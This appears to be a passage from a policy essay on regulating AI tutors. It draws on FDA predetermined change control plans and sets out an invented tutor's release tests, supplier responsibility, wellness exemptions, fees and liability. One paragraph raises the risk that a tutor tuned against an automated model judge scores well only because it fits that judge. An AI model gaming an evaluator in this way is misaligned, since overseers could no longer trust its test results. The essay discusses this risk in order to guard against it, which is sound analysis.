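A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress created an exception. The maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the changes in the plan without asking again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates a version that the FDA issued in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

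- The *description of modifications* lists each change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether it will reach every user or only some sites.
- The *modification protocol* sets out the data, test method and pass mark for each change, and how the maker will tell users about it.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

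The FDA wants a plan to contain only a few specific changes that the maker can test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. The maker should test them on data kept apart from the training data. If a change misses its pass mark and the maker can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it should record the failure and not release the change. A maker that departs from its plan generally breaks the law.

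The maker should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the one before it, because small losses could add up. If each update were allowed to be 2 percentage points less accurate than the previous version, ten updates could lower accuracy by 20 points without any of them failing the comparison.

The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical products. In one example, software for family doctors analyses photographs of skin lesions, and its plan covers new phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum standard. The maker can add two smartphones after showing that the software works equally well on them, but would need a new review to use a heat-sensing camera or to sell a version for patients to use by themselves. In another example, a company makes a planned change to ventilator software but can't use the reference standard named in its plan. The company probably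 needs a new review because it has changed the test.

### How one company used its plan

Fibresolve, made by the company IMVARIA, reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose a serious lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The first version used only the scan. The second added another kind of AI model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested the update under its plan.

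They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Under the plan, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the researchers had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent, or three more patients detected, and specificity rose from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. The 95 percent interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed easily, although it may not have improved anything. The company kept the first version for patients without a lung capacity measurement.

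The limit of 10 points is generous for software that finds only about four in ten cases. Several of the researchers work for IMVARIA. If the company tests many future versions on the same 300 patients, one version will eventually look better by luck. But the pass mark was set before the results were known, and outsiders can now check the update against it, which they can seldom do when an AI tutor changes.

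The FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its review routes, according to Healthcare Dive. They are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7 percent, had one.

### A plan for an invented maths tutor

Suppose a company sells Sixths, an AI tutor for pupils aged 9 to 11 who practise fractions in lessons. A regulator has approved it with a plan that lets the company move to a newer language model from the same supplier up to twice a year. Before each move, the company reruns five tests:

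| Test | What the company runs | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mathematics | 2,000 replies to pupils' work | More than 12 replies with an error |
| Holding back answers | 1,000 long conversations in which a simulated pupil keeps asking for the answer | A full solution before any real attempt in more than 12 conversations |
| Distress | 300 conversations in which a simulated pupil hints at self-harm | Any reply that fails to direct the pupil to a person |
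| Language | 1,000 mistakes, each written once in standard English and once as a pupil still learning English might write it | Sixths recognises the mistake at least 3 percentage points less often in the second form |
| Learning | 1,330 pupils, randomly given the old or new model for one unit, then a test without AI | The 95 percent interval includes a loss of more than 0.1 SD |

The first two pass marks allow for luck. A tutor that made errors in 1 percent of its replies would make 20 in 2,000 on average, and would make 12 or fewer only about 4 percent of the time. If a company's tutor makes 12 or fewer, the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. The same reasoning rules out a 2 percent rate of giving away answers. By the rule of three, a distress test with no failures rules out a failure rate above 1 in 100.

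The learning test uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculations for trials that assign individual pupils. If the two models are equally good, Sixths has an 80 percent chance of passing. The company could finish the first four tests in days, but a unit on fractions might take six weeks. A model that arrived in January could not reach all pupils before March.

The company needs the old model for those weeks. Suppliers regularly retire language models, and if this one disappeared early, the company would have nothing to compare the new model with and nothing to return to if the new one failed. The company's contract should therefore keep the old model available until testing is over. Retirement also makes it hard to follow the FDA's advice about comparing each version with the original. After five updates, each of which might have lowered results by up to 0.1 SD, nobody could run the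 first version again. The company could instead compare Sixths with ordinary lessons every two years or so.

The company would probably use another language model to mark the thousands of test conversations. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating such automated judges. Judges from different model families may share errors, and a judge can change over time. If the company adjusted Sixths until it scored well, the score might show only that Sixths had been tuned to that judge. Teachers should therefore mark a random sample of the conversations without seeing the judge's marks, and the company should not change the judge during the tests.

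Some changes would fall outside the plan and need a fresh review:

- offering Sixths to younger pupils or for another subject
- letting pupils use it at home, without a teacher
- adding a voice, or a memory of what pupils say about themselves
- adding a mode that gives full answers on request
- moving to another supplier's model, which would send pupils' data to a different company
- changing any of the tests or pass marks

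Correcting a spelling mistake or adding practice questions would not need a review or the full set of tests. The company should be free to switch off a dangerous feature or return to the previous version immediately. The FDA asks device makers whether they have criteria for returning to a previous version.

It is unclear whether the FDA itself would accept a plan like this. Most of its examples involve retraining a known model or adding similar equipment, but the makers of Sixths can't describe a language model that their supplier has not yet released. They can only set the tests in advance. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA suggested that makers could rerun its proposed benchmarks on changed devices, but it has not adopted the idea.

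The EU AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems. A substantial change requires a new conformity assessment unless the maker described the change in its first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. The exception matters less for an AI tutor, because the maker would carry out any new assessment itself.

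### When three organisations share one product

Suppose Sixths starts giving pupils 5/6 as soon as they ask. The supplier may have altered the language model, the company may have written poor instructions for it, or the school may have turned on a setting that shows answers. A parent can't tell which happened.

Device law makes the manufacturer of a finished product responsible for it. A company that buys motors for its infusion pumps must choose its suppliers carefully and check that the motors meet its specifications. Since February 2026, American device makers have had to follow ISO 13485, an international quality standard. Under this standard, their purchasing terms should include, where applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before making significant changes.

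A language model is harder to control than a motor. The pump company can test a motor and know that it will be the same next month. The model behind Sixths runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier can alter it overnight, and a small education company has little power to demand notice. The company may also know little about the model it is buying. At the FDA's advisory meeting in 2024, committee members said that information about training data might be hard to get from commercial suppliers such as OpenAI, according to Sandalow and colleagues.

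The FDA has proposed "master files" to help with this. An AI model's supplier would voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model, which reviewers could consult when a device maker used it. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a supplier of gel capsules that tells the FDA how it makes them but keeps the recipe from the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that filing the information would not authorise the model for any use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

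The same division of responsibility would suit AI tutors. The company behind Sixths would answer to schools and the regulator, and could recover its losses from the supplier if the supplier had broken their contract. It would also run a few test conversations every day to notice unannounced changes before many pupils did.

The company should also limit what schools can alter. Ten on/off settings in Sixths, for example, would give 1,024 combinations, too many to test with pupils. The company could lock the settings that affect safety and test the most and least restrictive versions of the rest. A school that stayed within the permitted range would not be at fault if the tutor failed. A school that got around the locks, or gave Sixths to pupils it wasn't designed for, such as six-year-olds, should share the responsibility. The EU AI Act goes further by giving a school the maker's duties if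 it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

### Products that nobody sells as tutors

This applies only to products the regulator covers. A company that sold Sixths as a "study companion" might avoid review, and so might a general chatbot that millions of pupils use for homework.

The FDA says in *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, that it does not intend to examine low-risk products meant only for general wellness. A game can qualify if its maker says it improves concentration, but not if its maker says it treats autism. The FDA also lists "claims to enhance learning capacity" among its examples of wellness claims. An education regulator that copied this list would exempt the AI tutors it wanted to review.

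To count as low risk under the FDA's policy, a product must not pierce the skin, sit inside the body or use technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. These criteria work well for fitness trackers but are much harder to apply to a chatbot, which might harm someone by responding badly to a message about suicide. None of the FDA's worked examples is a chatbot. The agency also warns that fitting the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

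The Congressional Research Service calls the FDA's recent approach "somewhat deregulatory". The law firm Honigman agrees that the new guidance gives companies more flexibility, but says it is not a wholesale revision.

Chatbots that people use for emotional support are more disputed. In November 2025, an FDA committee discussed treating some of them as medical devices. *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that these chatbots offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises and don't claim to treat any illness. It accepts regulation for apps marketed as treatments for depression. It also argues that the chatbots are cheap, are available at night when therapists are scarce, and resemble educational chatbots more than medical advisers.

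The argument about access is reasonable, but the article's own evidence weakens the argument about purpose. It praises one chatbot, Therabot, for reducing depressive symptoms by 51 percent. Someone with depression who relies on such a product needs it to work safely whether or not its maker calls it a treatment. Likewise, a pupil who learns fractions from a chatbot needs it to work safely even if nobody advertised it as a tutor.

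An education regulator could reduce the problem by considering more than the product's name. The FDA looks at a wellness product's advertising, screens and functions as well as its label. Under that approach, a general chatbot with a guided-learning mode would count as a tutor, at least in that mode. A government could also require approval for any chatbot that a school gives to pupils, whatever its maker calls it.

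Neither rule would cover a pupil who uses an ordinary chatbot on her own phone, as many American teenagers say they do when their schools ban AI. Strict approval might encourage this if the approved tutor refuses to give answers and a free chatbot supplies them. For use at home, governments would need rules that apply to every chatbot children use, whatever the maker says the product is for. One such rule could require chatbots to respond safely to signs of distress.

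### Fees and the cost of evidence

Reason puts the FDA's annual registration fee for a device company at $11,423. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the standard application fees were $26,067 for a 510(k), $173,782 for De Novo classification and $579,272 for premarket approval. Companies with annual sales of up to $100 million could pay a quarter of these application fees.

Suppose the company behind Sixths has 20,000 pupils and charges $15 for each, about what Khan Academy charged in Tennessee. Its income would be $300,000 a year. With the small-business discount, registration and a 510(k) application would cost $17,940, about 6 percent of that income. That would be a significant expense, but the company could probably survive it.

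A good trial would cost far more. If each school cost $5,000 to recruit and test, a trial with 65 schools would cost $325,000, more than the company earns in a year. A rival that charged the same price and had two million pupils could pay for it with about 1 percent of its income.

Updates would widen the gap, because the small company would have to repeat its tests every time its supplier released a new model, perhaps at an inconvenient moment. Google makes both a language model and a tutor, so it can plan them together. Adam Sparks's complaint that his product would change before a trial ended would therefore apply even more strongly to companies that do not control the model they use.

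If a regulator copied the 510(k) route, the first company would pay for a trial, and later companies could instead show that their tutors were equivalent to the first. This would lower prices and bring in competitors, but it would also discourage companies from going first. Relying on equivalence would be risky for AI tutors in particular, because two products with the same purpose and similar hints can have different effects on learning.

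### Protection from lawsuits

Premarket approval gives device makers legal protection that they value. The US Supreme Court has held that federal law generally blocks injury claims under state law against devices approved this way. The Court reasoned that juries should not second-guess a safety decision the FDA has made after a rigorous review. Patients can sometimes still sue the maker of an approved device for breaking the FDA's rules. Clearance through the 510(k) route generally doesn't protect makers from state injury claims.

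Lawyers disagree about whether makers keep their protection when software changes after approval. In 2019, while the FDA was still developing its change plans, Bloomberg Law reported that some makers could lose it if an altered device was no longer the one the FDA had approved. Nathan Brown, a lawyer who advises on FDA matters, argued that the protection should last as long as changes stayed within the approved scope, because the FDA would be approving the method as well as the device. Lawrence Centola, who works on product liability cases, saw a "gray area". David Ferrera, another lawyer, doubted that the new process would be rigorous enough to justify any protection.

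Approval of AI tutors would not automatically bring the same protection from lawsuits, which comes from a law about medical devices. Companies would probably ask for that protection, and it could encourage them to accept a strict review. But it would leave a family without compensation if the regulator made a mistake, and families can't easily refuse a tutor that a school requires. Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose internal records that a regulator never saw. A legislature could reasonably refuse any protection to tutors that had passed only laboratory tests, and should be cautious about granting it even after a trial.

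### Risk classes and publicly funded trials

Supporters of approval can reply that most products need not go through the full approval process. Device regulators already require far less of a tongue depressor than of a pacemaker. The maker of a program that offers hints written by teachers could start selling it after registering it and declaring that it met basic rules. An AI tutor for optional practice might have to pass conversation tests like those for Sixths. Only tutors that replaced a large share of ordinary teaching, or that schools required young children to use, would need a trial before wide release. A regulator can also relax the rules as it gains experience. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA can exempt whole types of class II device from 510(k) review, and it has considered doing so for several kinds of AI in radiology.

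Risk classes would give companies a reason to understate their products' risks. The regulator would have to check how schools used each tutor, and move one described as optional practice to a higher class if it had become the main lesson.

Governments could pay for the remaining trials, as the Institute of Education Sciences and the Education Endowment Foundation already do for other programmes, so that small companies would not have to. Testing several products together would also cut costs. Five separate trials with 65 schools each would need 325 schools. If the five tutors shared one comparison group, about 200 schools would give nearly the same precision for each tutor, with about 33 schools using each tutor and 33 using none. At $5,000 a school, the total would fall from about $1.6 million to $1 million.

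Public money would not speed up the results, and someone would have to choose which five tutors to include. A lottery among the tutors that had passed the laboratory tests would give small companies the same chance as Google of being included.
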